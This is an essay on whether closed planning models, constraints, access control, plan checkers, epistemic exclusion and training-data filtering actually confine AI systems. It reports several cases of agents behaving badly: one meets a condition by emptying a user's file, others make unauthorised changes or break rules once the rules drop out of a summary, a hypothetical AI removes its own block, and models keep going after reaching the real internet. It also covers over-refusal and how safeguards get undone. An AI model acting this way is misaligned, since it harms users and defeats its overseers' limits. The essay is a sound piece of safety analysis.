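Accidents like the one with HUME's light switches count against the idea that a planner will leave alone whatever its model leaves out. The argument for that idea has three steps:

1. A plan can mention only what the model represents.
2. What a plan cannot mention, the planner cannot pursue as a means to its goal.
3. So the planner's influence stays within the model.

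A plan mentions only what the model represents, because the planner builds it by filling names from the model into descriptions of actions. In the box example, there are six pairs of adjoining places, and the robot can push the box either way between the places in each pair. Every plan is therefore a sequence drawn from twelve possible pushes, so no plan opens a drawer.

Even if a planner cannot pursue anything its plans cannot represent, it can still affect such things, because its influence depends on what its actions do, not on what it chose them to achieve. The action push(A, doorway) changes four atoms in the model, but when a robot carries it out in a building, the box hits whatever is in the way, including objects the model leaves out.

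### Four versions of the same task

The robot again has to bring the box from room A to room B, through the doorway or along the longer corridor, and the planner returns the shortest plan it finds. The vase stands in the doorway in every version except the last, where both routes are locked and the only key is in a drawer in room A.

| The model and the goal | Plan | Result in the world |
|---|---|---|
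| The model has no vase | doorway, 2 pushes | box in B, vase broken |
| The model has the vase, but the goal is only about the box | doorway, 2 pushes | box in B, vase broken |
| The model has the vase, and a constraint forbids breaking it | corridor, 4 pushes | box in B, vase intact |
| The model has the locks but no key | none | box still in A |

The vase example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which argues that a robot rewarded only for moving a box will probably knock over a vase in its path. If the model has no vase, the planner gains nothing by breaking it but also can't plan to avoid it. If the vase had stood in corridor c2, it would have survived only by luck, since the planner would have found the same plan.

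Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, define a side effect as any change that a plan causes in the real world and that the goal did not explicitly prescribe. They specify "in the real world" because an inaccurate model can fail to predict such a change. By this definition, the broken vase is a side effect whether or not the model includes it.

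Suppose the modeller now adds the vase, along with the fact that pushing a box into its location will break it. The planner correctly predicts the damage but still chooses the doorway, because both routes achieve the goal, At(box, B), and the doorway takes two fewer pushes. A more complete model therefore does not protect the vase unless something also makes the planner prefer to keep it intact.

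One way to do this is to have the planner disturb as little as possible. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, count one side effect for every atom that a plan makes true or false without the goal requiring it, and look for the plan with the fewest. Both routes have at least three side effects: the robot is no longer in A, it is now in B, and the box is no longer in A. Going through the doorway adds a fourth, the broken vase, so this planner takes the corridor. If we remove the vase from the model, both routes have three, and the planner again has no reason to avoid the doorway.

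A constraint is more direct. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) studies planners that receive a formula that must stay false throughout the plan. If the formula is "the vase is broken", the planner rejects the doorway route at the first push, which would break the vase, and finds the route through the corridor. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of test environments for learning programs, includes a similar choice, in which a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. The designers want the agent to take a longer path that pushes the box right rather than down, because the box can then be moved back. But a modeller can write such a constraint only if the model includes a term for the vase.

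In the version with the locks, suppose both doors are locked and the planner has an action for unlocking a door with a key. Domain closure implies that there are no keys, so no action is possible in the initial state. The planner examines that one state and reports that no plan exists, which is true of the model but not of the building. A planner that can posit objects, as Hanheide's and HUME can, might instead assume that there is a key in the drawer. It would then plan to open the drawer, check for the key, take it, unlock the doorway and push the box through.

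Here the closed model did prevent the robot from using the key, which would have been a means to its goal, because the planner could not include the key in a plan. If the owner locked both doors to keep the robot in room A, this served her purpose. If a cleaner locked them out of habit, it only stopped the work. The vase was not a means to the goal, and leaving it out of the model means the robot will not plan to go round it, although it also will not plan to use it as a doorstop.

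### A circuit that used radio signals

These examples support the claim that a planner cannot pursue what its plans cannot mention, but they all involve a search that compares candidates in a model. Some searches instead try each candidate in the world and keep the ones that work, and these searches can come to rely on things nobody represented.

An experiment by Paul Layzell did this by accident. He tried to produce an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times per second (25 kHz), from ten transistors and no capacitors (Bird and Layzell, 2002, *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*). A PC ran an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines its best candidates. Each candidate was a list of settings for the switches that connected the transistors. The PC set the switches on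 a real circuit board, waited 5 milliseconds, and measured the output 20 times over 2 milliseconds.

The score was

a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

where *a* is the average strength (amplitude) of the output, *f* is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies measured, and *k* is a constant that converts frequency into volts. The second term is largest when the frequency is steady and on target. At 60 Hz or below, the score was just *a*, because Layzell wanted to exclude the 50 Hz hum of the mains supply. He rewarded strength even if the output was only noise, since a random network of transistors almost never oscillates and the search would otherwise have had nothing to build on.

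Ten of the twenty runs produced oscillators within 1 per cent of the target. But some other high-scoring circuits did not oscillate stably. They had apparently amplified radio signals from nearby PCs, which stayed steady enough over 2 milliseconds to give the circuits a good score. The tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, connected to an open switch with a very high resistance. The output voltage of many of these circuits rose when somebody brought a hand close.

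A list of switch settings cannot represent radio, aerials or computers, yet the search found circuits that used all three to get a high score, because it measured each candidate in a room that contained them. Layzell had foreseen and excluded one outside signal, the mains hum, but not the others. Another circuit worked only while an oscilloscope was connected to it, and some stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

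So the second step of the argument fails for searches that test their candidates in the world, but the same experiment supports it for searches in a model. Bird and Layzell argue that anyone who writes a simulation limits the interactions a search can discover, because the simulation contains only what its author thought relevant. Before Layzell's evolved oscillators were explained, a simulation that included all the stray capacitance expected in the circuit failed to reproduce their oscillation, so a search inside that simulation would have rejected the oscillators.

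A planner that learns from experience can fall between these two kinds of search. Suppose our robot times each push and uses the averages as costs. A colleague usually opens the heavy fire door in the corridor when she sees the robot coming, so the corridor is faster and the planner starts choosing it. The plan now depends on the colleague, although the model includes no term for her.

### Variables that the objective leaves out

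An optimiser can also do harm systematically. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote that a system optimising a function of *n* variables, when its objective depends on only *k* of them, will often "set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If we care about one of those variables, we may strongly dislike the solution.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out when this happens. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and prefers more of each. A robot receives an objective that includes only J of them, where J < L. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum value.

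Their example is a website that recommends content. The designer wants a high sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Suppose each amount starts at 5 and cannot fall below 0. The squares add up to 4 × 25 = 100, and the total value is 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, the best allocation gives each of them √50, or about 7.1, and leaves nothing for diversity or well-being. The objective rises from 10 to 14.1, while the total value falls from 20 to 14.1.

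Their first theorem generalises this result. If the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective is at its minimum there. If one were not, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, and score higher.

This need not be a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable. The second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Let C(s) ≤ 0 mean that state *s* is possible and let U(s) be its value to the person. For every level *u*, the set

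{ s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u }

must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, if we change the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worse than *u*. At least one attribute missing from the objective must also be able to fall low enough. Optimising any incomplete objective of this kind then eventually brings the person's utility down to *u* or below, however low we set *u*. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove the converse too: without compactness, there is some incomplete objective for which this guarantee fails.

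Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems concern what the objective omits, not what the robot's model omits. They treat the robot as a black box and assume that it eventually does as well on its objective as the real world allows. A robot with a narrow model will often fall short of that. It cannot deliberately trade away something its model leaves out, and a classical planner stops once its goal holds. The theorems therefore do not explain why a vase missing from the model breaks. They fit better when the model includes vases and the planner must move as many boxes per hour as possible, because it will then sacrifice any vase that slows it down.

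Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the problem disappears if the robot holds constant every attribute that its objective leaves out, because any gain on the objective is then a real gain. They admit that this is difficult when those attributes are numerous and unknown. For example, a robot with no symbol for the vase cannot check that the vase has stayed the same.

### Side effects of incomplete models

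A separate literature covers harm caused by things missing from the model itself. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes real cases. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing them around the house. Another, in South Korea, caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. Both machines may have been doing their job as well as possible given the information they had.

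In one of their cases, which resembles the key in the drawer, self-driving cars in Boston stopped for seagulls that stood in the street and would not move. The cars' model didn't include the fact that edging forward would startle the birds, so the cars waited until engineers added it. The gap kept the cars from an action that was both useful and harmless.

Saisubramanian and colleagues consider such gaps inevitable. A modeller would have to list every indirect effect of each action and every circumstance that could stop it from working, and builders often learn of a side effect only after people start using the machine. Some gaps are deliberate. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (2019) deals with planners that use a simplified model to save time, and may then have to stop and replan in a state where stopping is unsafe. Using the full model would always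 reduce these side effects, but the time saving would be lost. Simplifying the model adds a danger here, which we would not expect if narrow models confined planners.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) proposes two remedies for side effects that the model omits. It considers a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box across it, because the robot's model doesn't include the effect on the rug.

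The robot can learn from feedback which actions to avoid. It need not observe the damage, but its model must distinguish the actions that cause it. Our model has a term for the doorway, so the robot could learn that pushing a box into the doorway is bad even though the model has no term for the vase. It would then keep avoiding the doorway after somebody had moved the vase. The user also sets a slack, the amount of performance on the main task that the robot may give up. In our example the corridor takes two more pushes than the doorway, so a slack of one push would rule out the corridor and leave the vase in danger.

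The other remedy is to change the surroundings. A person who can predict the robot's route can roll up the rug or move the vase, and this works no matter how little the model contains. But it protects only the things the person thinks of, in places the person can rearrange.

Klassen, McIlraith and Muise explain that researchers in classical planning paid little attention to side effects because the same people usually wrote the model and the goal by hand, and included only the effects that mattered for the task. If programs learn models from data, the person who sets the goal may not know what the model contains and may leave more of what they want out of the goal. But a learned model may also include terms for vases and rugs, which would let the planner detect damage that the person did not think of.

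### When the agent knows about the vase

Recent tests of computer-using language models show how often they damage things they have information about. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 150 harmless requests and automatically checked whether the agents completed each task and whether they caused a particular kind of harm. On average, the agents completed 95 per cent of the tasks, but only 37 per cent without causing the harm.

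An agent was asked to append the contents of one file to another and renumber the lines, using a script that would not append the same material again if somebody ran it twice. The agent met this condition by emptying the first file, so that there was nothing left to append. This damage was the agent's means of meeting the condition, whereas the vase in the doorway broke as a by-product. The agent could use the damage this way only because it could refer to the file.

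These figures do not estimate how often agents cause harm in ordinary work, because Chen and colleagues had a program rewrite each task until some weaker agent completed it and did the damage, then kept the best 150 of 1,046 such cases. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports lower rates for 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Across eleven models, 15.2 per cent of runs included a change that the user had not authorised. Many of these changes came from ambiguous requests that the agent should have clarified first. With those tasks excluded, 4.1 per cent of the runs that achieved the goal also included an unauthorised change.

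### When a narrow model does block a scheme

Someone who accepts all this could still make the weaker claim that a closed model prevents elaborate schemes that depend on things outside it, even if it does not prevent broken vases. Suppose that getting through the locked door takes four steps in order: go to the drawer, open it, take the key and unlock the door. A robot choosing at random among twenty movements at each step would get all four right about once in 160,000 attempts (20⁴). One careless push can break a vase, but a scheme needs something to select its steps, and a planner that searches a closed model cannot select steps that the model cannot represent.

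This reply is correct for the planner in the example. A route planner with twelve possible pushes will not plan to obtain a key. But the protection depends on several facts about the system as well as the closed-world assumption.

The system must compare its candidates only in the model. If it also learns from what happens in the world, it may come to exploit something it has no term for, as Layzell's circuits did. The model must also stay closed, so no other part of the system may add objects to it. In HUME, a language model added objects between searches.

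The available actions matter at least as much as the list of objects. A push has limited uses, but an agent whose only action is to run any text on a command line can delete files, change permissions or contact other computers. XII, for example, could plan to use `chmod` to gain access to a directory whose files were not in its model.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* offers some evidence that agents make fewer unauthorised changes when fewer related items surround the one they are asked to work on. They made such changes in 9.4 per cent of runs when that item stood largely alone, and in about 21 or 22 per cent when it belonged to a series or thread or had related records in other tools. In one type of task, the user asked for a reply to a customer's email, and some agents also commented on a linked internal ticket. An agent without access to the ticket could not have done so. The tasks also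 varied in other ways, so the difference is only a correlation.

What the model omits also matters. An agent cannot plan to use a key it has no record of, but it loses a reason to hold back when a prohibition is missing from its record. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) had agents do routine work, such as sorting a mailbox, under rules that limited what they could do. During long tasks, the system replaced the record of earlier steps with a summary. In four kinds of work, when a forbidden action was available, agents never broke the rules if the summary kept them, but took the forbidden action in 87 per cent of runs if it left them out. Agents also never broke the rules in tests where no forbidden action was possible, though this follows from how Ying and colleagues defined a violation.

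## Boundaries that were designed to confine

Someone who wants to protect the vase can change the planner's model, add something to its goal, forbid some of its actions, or change its surroundings by moving the vase. Researchers and engineers have designed limits of all four kinds, and unlike the closed-world assumption, these limits were meant to confine the planner.

### Weld and Etzioni's two constraints

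In the same year, two of the researchers who built XII took up the problem of harmful plans in *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994). The title comes from Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks a softbot to bring a disk's usage below 90 per cent, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody has backed up. In another, a robot fills a pothole but leaves its steamroller in the middle of a busy highway.

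They considered giving the planner a utility function, which scores every state of the world. But the planner would then have to search for the best plan, and in the worst case it would examine every possible plan. They proposed two simpler constraints instead.

The first, dont-disturb(C), is for conditions so hazardous that the planner should never cause them. Let W₀ be the initial state and Wⱼ the state after the *j*th action. For every *j* and every way θ of putting names in place of the variables in C, the plan must satisfy

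if W₀ ⊨ Cθ then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

where ⊨ means that the statement on the right is true in the state. So any instance of C that is true at the start must still be true after each action. The planner does not have to repair existing violations. If the constraint is that Gore's files be protected from readers, and one of them is already readable, the planner can leave it readable. These constraints can therefore never conflict with one another, because a plan with no actions satisfies them all.

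The second constraint, restore(C), applies only to the final state. Weld and Etzioni wanted a robot to close the drawers it had opened and a softbot to recompress the files it had uncompressed.

They also ranked dont-disturb constraints above the goal, and the goal above restore constraints. The softbot should therefore refuse a request to free disk space if it can do so only by destroying protected files, but it should do its job even if it has to leave a file uncompressed.

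### How the planner checks an action

Weld and Etzioni write the rule against deleting files without a backup as

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

This means that *f* is on tape or is a file. As long as paper.tex exists, the second half is true. Deleting paper.tex makes the second half false, so the first half has to be true.

Before the planner adds an action to a plan, it compares each of the action's effects with each constraint and works out when the effect would break the constraint. For `rm paper.tex`, which deletes the file, the answer is "when paper.tex is not on tape". The planner then has up to four options:

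- **Disavow:** If the effect is already true in the initial state, the planner can add the action.
- **Confront:** If the effect happens only under some condition, the planner can add the action and also plan to make that condition false. In PDDL's briefcase example, it could take out the paycheck before moving the briefcase.
- **Evade:** The planner can make another part of the constraint true, for instance by copying paper.tex to tape first.
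- **Refuse:** The planner can reject the action and look for another way to reach the goal.

Because paper.tex exists and `rm` deletes it unconditionally, only the last two options are available here.

Each check is quick. Checking an action with four effects against a constraint with two literals takes about 4 × 2 = 8 comparisons. It is harder to predict how the checks change the search as a whole. Rejecting actions leaves fewer plans to consider, but the planner may have to search much deeper to find a safe one, and it may never stop.

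For restore constraints, the planner first finds a plan for the goal and then adds clean-up goals, dropping any it cannot achieve. This can miss a tidy plan. If two actions would achieve the goal and one makes a mess that nothing can clean up, the planner may already have chosen that one. Weld and Etzioni did not encounter this problem in the cases they studied, partly, they say, because most actions on files and in kitchens are reversible.

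A dont-disturb constraint limits the permitted actions, while a restore constraint adds to the goal. Both depend on the planner's model. Weld and Etzioni assumed that the planner had complete and correct information about the initial state, that only the agent changed the world, and that each action's description listed all of the action's effects. If we add dont-disturb(Intact(x)) to the box example but the description of push still does not mention breaking anything, the planner finds no conflict and the robot pushes the box into the vase.

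A missing fact can lead the planner to take unnecessary precautions or too few. If nobody has recorded that paper.tex is on tape, the planner treats it as not backed up and copies it again, which only wastes time. But suppose the same directory contains draft.tex, which is missing from the model. If the planner is considering a command that deletes everything in the directory, it will copy the files in its model, run the command, and destroy draft.tex.

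Weld and Etzioni wrote that the most important question they had left open was how to weaken the assumptions of complete information and a static world. They also foresaw trouble with the other half of Asimov's rule, which forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction. A robot with incomplete information might refuse useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent.

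### Safety constraints in PDDL

In the 1998 PDDL manual, Ghallab and colleagues adopted a version of this idea, along with the example about files and tape. A modeller could list safety constraints for a domain, and, as with dont-disturb, the planner did not have to repair violations that already existed.

However, a plan may break one of these constraints if the constraint is true again at the end. A softbot could make a private file readable, do its work and protect the file again, even though somebody might have read it in the meantime. The rule is therefore weaker than dont-disturb, but it is stricter than restore because the goal cannot override it.

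For the 2000 competition, Bacchus dropped these constraints, which nobody had used, but kept the closed-world assumption. This would be a strange choice if the planning community had seen both as safeguards.

Related features returned with PDDL 3.0, the version for the 2006 competition. According to ICAPS, it added constraints on the whole course of a plan, and preferences that a plan may violate with some loss of quality.

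### Refusing whatever nobody has allowed

In computer security, the principle of fail-safe defaults closely resembles the closed-world assumption. A user or program has no access to anything unless a rule grants it. Shostack + Friends' *Friday Star Wars* (2005), a blog post about a paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, traces the principle to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965.

A planner can record a fact as unknown and send the robot to look, but a program that receives a request for a file must grant or refuse it. OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet* says the application "cannot remain neutral" when no rule matches, so it needs a default. Lecture slides from the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona call the two possible defaults a closed policy, which refuses whatever the rules do not permit, and an open policy, which permits whatever they do not forbid.

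Suppose the only rule about a payroll file is that Ana may read it. Under a closed policy, Ben cannot read it and Ana cannot change it. The same reasoning applies to the empty cells in Reiter's table of teachers, but there the conclusion can be false, because a teacher may have a student whom nobody entered. The computer makes the conclusion about Ben true by refusing him access, so the only possible mistake is that the policy doesn't match what the file's owner wanted.

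The closed policy also makes mistakes easier to notice. If Ben is wrongly denied access, he will probably complain, and somebody will add a rule. Under an open policy, if somebody forgets to exclude Ben, he can read the file and has no reason to mention it.

This limit restricts which actions are permitted, and a separate program enforces it, so it works even if the planner has a record of the file and a plan that needs it. Its weakness is usually that somebody has granted too many permissions. Portland State University's *Access Control and Authorization*, a course page, attributes almost every attack that gains extra privileges to a user or program that already had more than it needed. A softbot that is allowed to run `chmod`, for example, can extend its own permissions. OWASP adds that granting more permissions later is easier than taking away ones that people are used to having.

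Permission to take an action also covers the action's side effects. If the robot is allowed to push boxes through the doorway, access control will not stop it from breaking the vase in the process.

### The conditions an automated vehicle is designed for

Engineers who build automated vehicles set a similar limit, called the operational design domain. This is the set of conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work, including types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. A shuttle's domain might be the mapped streets of one district, in daylight, without snow, at up to 40 kilometres per hour. If it starts to snow, the shuttle must hand over to a human driver or bring itself to a safe stop, depending on its level of automation.

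The engineers list what is included and treat everything else as outside, as in a closed model. But a closed model leaves out whatever is outside, while the shuttle has to recognise it. If the shuttle cannot represent snow, its records don't change when snow begins to fall, and it keeps driving. A limit of this kind therefore requires more knowledge of the outside world.

The operational design domain limits what a vehicle may do, depending on its surroundings. It fails if the vehicle does not notice that conditions have changed, or if the engineers never listed the condition that matters. For instance, an unfamiliar kind of scooter can appear on a permitted street in permitted weather.

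### Checking a language model's plan against rules

A language model can propose a plan for a household robot, and a separate program can check it before the robot moves. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that simulates each plan and compares it with a fixed set of safety rules. If the plan would run a microwave with a metal pot inside, the checker reports a spark hazard, and the language model revises the plan.

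Wu and colleagues had another language model draft some of the rules from safety documents and cite the sentences it relied on. A human expert then accepted, corrected or rejected each draft. This produced 92 rules in two days.

The system was built to restrict a planner, but its designers chose an open-world logic because they considered the closed-world assumption incompatible with a robot that has incomplete and ambiguous information from its cameras. If nobody has recorded what a pot is made of, a closed-world checker would treat it as non-metal and might approve a dangerous plan. The designers' checker treats the material as unknown and asks the user.

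They tested the system on simulated household tasks, some of which were inherently unsafe, so that the robot should have refused them:

| | Plans with hazardous actions | Tasks completed | Unsafe tasks not refused | Safe tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 11.9% | 56.8% | 32.7% | 16.5% |
| Rules in the prompt, no checker | 0.9% | 70.5% | 13.3% | 21.4% |
| Checker that only rejects plans | 0% | 63.4% | 15.9% | 33.0% |
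| Checker that explains the problem | 0% | 77.3% | 12.1% | 20.2% |

Most of the reduction in hazardous plans came from giving the language model the rules, and the checker removed the rest. Explaining the problem mattered more for usefulness, since the language model abandoned a third of the safe tasks when the checker rejected its plans without explaining why. Even the full system failed to refuse about one in eight unsafe tasks, presumably because the robot's plans for them contained no action that counted as hazardous.

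The result of 0 per cent also depends on the rules. Wu and colleagues used rules from two sources and tested two versions of the system to separate each source's contribution. Hazardous plans rose to 1.0 per cent in one version and 11.0 per cent in the other, which is almost as many as with no checker. They acknowledge that the system cannot protect against risks that its rules do not cover.

The checker also depends on the description of the scene. For this test, people had verified the descriptions by hand. The system's own method of describing scenes from images was 76.3 per cent accurate in a separate test of 30 scenes. When Wu and colleagues introduced errors such as an object recorded as both plastic and metal, or a liquid of unknown type, the checker always responded with a question. But an overlooked bottle of chemicals produces neither a contradiction nor an unknown value, and Wu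 and colleagues warn that missing a single such object could keep the checker from detecting the hazard. They chose their method of describing scenes partly to reduce these omissions.

The checker limits the permitted actions, as Weld and Etzioni's planner did, and a gap in the model can defeat either.

### Keeping a system from thinking about something

A limit on an AI's model of the world would be most similar to the closed-world assumption. In *Epistemic exclusion* (2015), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, describes a hypothetical AI that does not model some part of reality, or models it only crudely. One purpose would be to stop the AI from modelling human minds in enough detail to manipulate its programmers. Yudkowsky also wanted the limit to be stable, meaning that the AI would not want to remove it.

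He noted that nobody had investigated how to do this, and that the main obstacle is how closely facts are connected. Suppose we want an AI that does not know what is in your basement but predicts everything else in the world very well. A freezer there would affect the electricity bill, the noise in the kitchen and how often you buy frozen food. To predict these accurately, the AI might invent an unnamed quantity that behaves exactly as a freezer would, which would effectively give it a model of the basement.

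Yudkowsky's other example is a mathematician who must never find out whether 333 is prime. The mathematician would have to avoid adding up its digits, since 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 and any number whose digits add up to a multiple of 3 is divisible by 3. The mathematician would also have to avoid multiplying 3 by 100 + 10 + 1, which equals 333.

A classical planner has no such difficulty, because the modeller chooses all its facts. Nothing in our six-place model depends on whether there is a vase. This works only because the model contains so little. The more a system learns and infers for itself, the more ways it has to rediscover what somebody left out. Yudkowsky did think a partial exclusion might be good enough in practice, because most reasons for excluding something do not require the system to be totally ignorant of it.

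The exclusion might also fail because the AI removes it. An online essay, *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, imagines an AI whose designers have blocked it from thinking about distant alien superintelligences, in case these found a way to influence it. The AI notices the block but cannot tell who put it there. The aliens might have, so it removes the block to find out. The essay gives only this one scenario, as its author admits, and the argument applies only to a system that can examine and change its own reasoning, unlike a planner such as STRIPS, which cannot discover that its model has no word for "vase".

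### Removing a subject from the training data

Developers already limit what language models know in a more modest way. They remove documents about a dangerous subject before training, so that the model never learns it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most leading laboratories do some basic filtering for safety.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works for biology that could be relevant to weapons, using harmless questions as a substitute for dangerous knowledge. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. Their filter flagged documents that contained suspicious terms. In one version, a second program then checked the content of the flagged documents. That program could keep a sentence advising people to cover their coughs to avoid spreading pathogens, although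 "pathogens" was on the list of terms. The strictest version skipped this second step and removed 8.42 per cent of the documents from the main stage of training.

The filtered language models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on biology questions that did not list possible answers. This limit was hard to undo, even when O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the missing kind of text. Safeguards added after the original training failed after less than a tenth as much further training.

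Supplying the information in the prompt was much more effective. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers and asked each question with and without the abstract. The filtered language models performed well when given the abstract. They could read and use facts they had not learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the same point about language models that can search the internet.

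A second safeguard, called circuit breaking, disrupts a language model's internal processing when the subject comes up. Filtered models with it resisted answering even when given the abstract. But none of the combinations that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood both further training and the abstract together. They studied fairly small models and used only multiple-choice questions, so larger systems may behave differently.

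Filtering training data limits what a language model knows, which is the counterpart of a planner's model. New information defeats this limit much as a report of a vase would change a closed model. The limit may also fail earlier, if the filter misses something. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* notes that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, and that an early language model knew some basic French although its training data seemed to contain none. Catching nearly everything also means removing material that should stay. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a filter that found 98 per cent of the unwanted material, but only 44 per cent of what it removed was unwanted.

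O'Brien and colleagues also distinguish knowledge from tendencies. Filtering seems to work for precise scientific facts that appear in only a few documents. Other researchers have had less success using it to prevent toxic language or compliance with harmful requests, neither of which requires specialised knowledge. A language model trained without the relevant biology may still try to answer a dangerous question if somebody provides the facts.

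### A boundary that existed only in the instructions

A limit can also fail because someone described it but didn't put it in place. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which its Claude language models entered real organisations' computer systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The language models tended to ignore or misread evidence that they had reached the real internet, although one eventually recognised this and stopped. Like a closed-world model that omits a real door, the instructions affected what the language models took to be true but not what their actions could reach. Disconnecting the computers would have limited that reach, and Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests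 had been isolated as intended.
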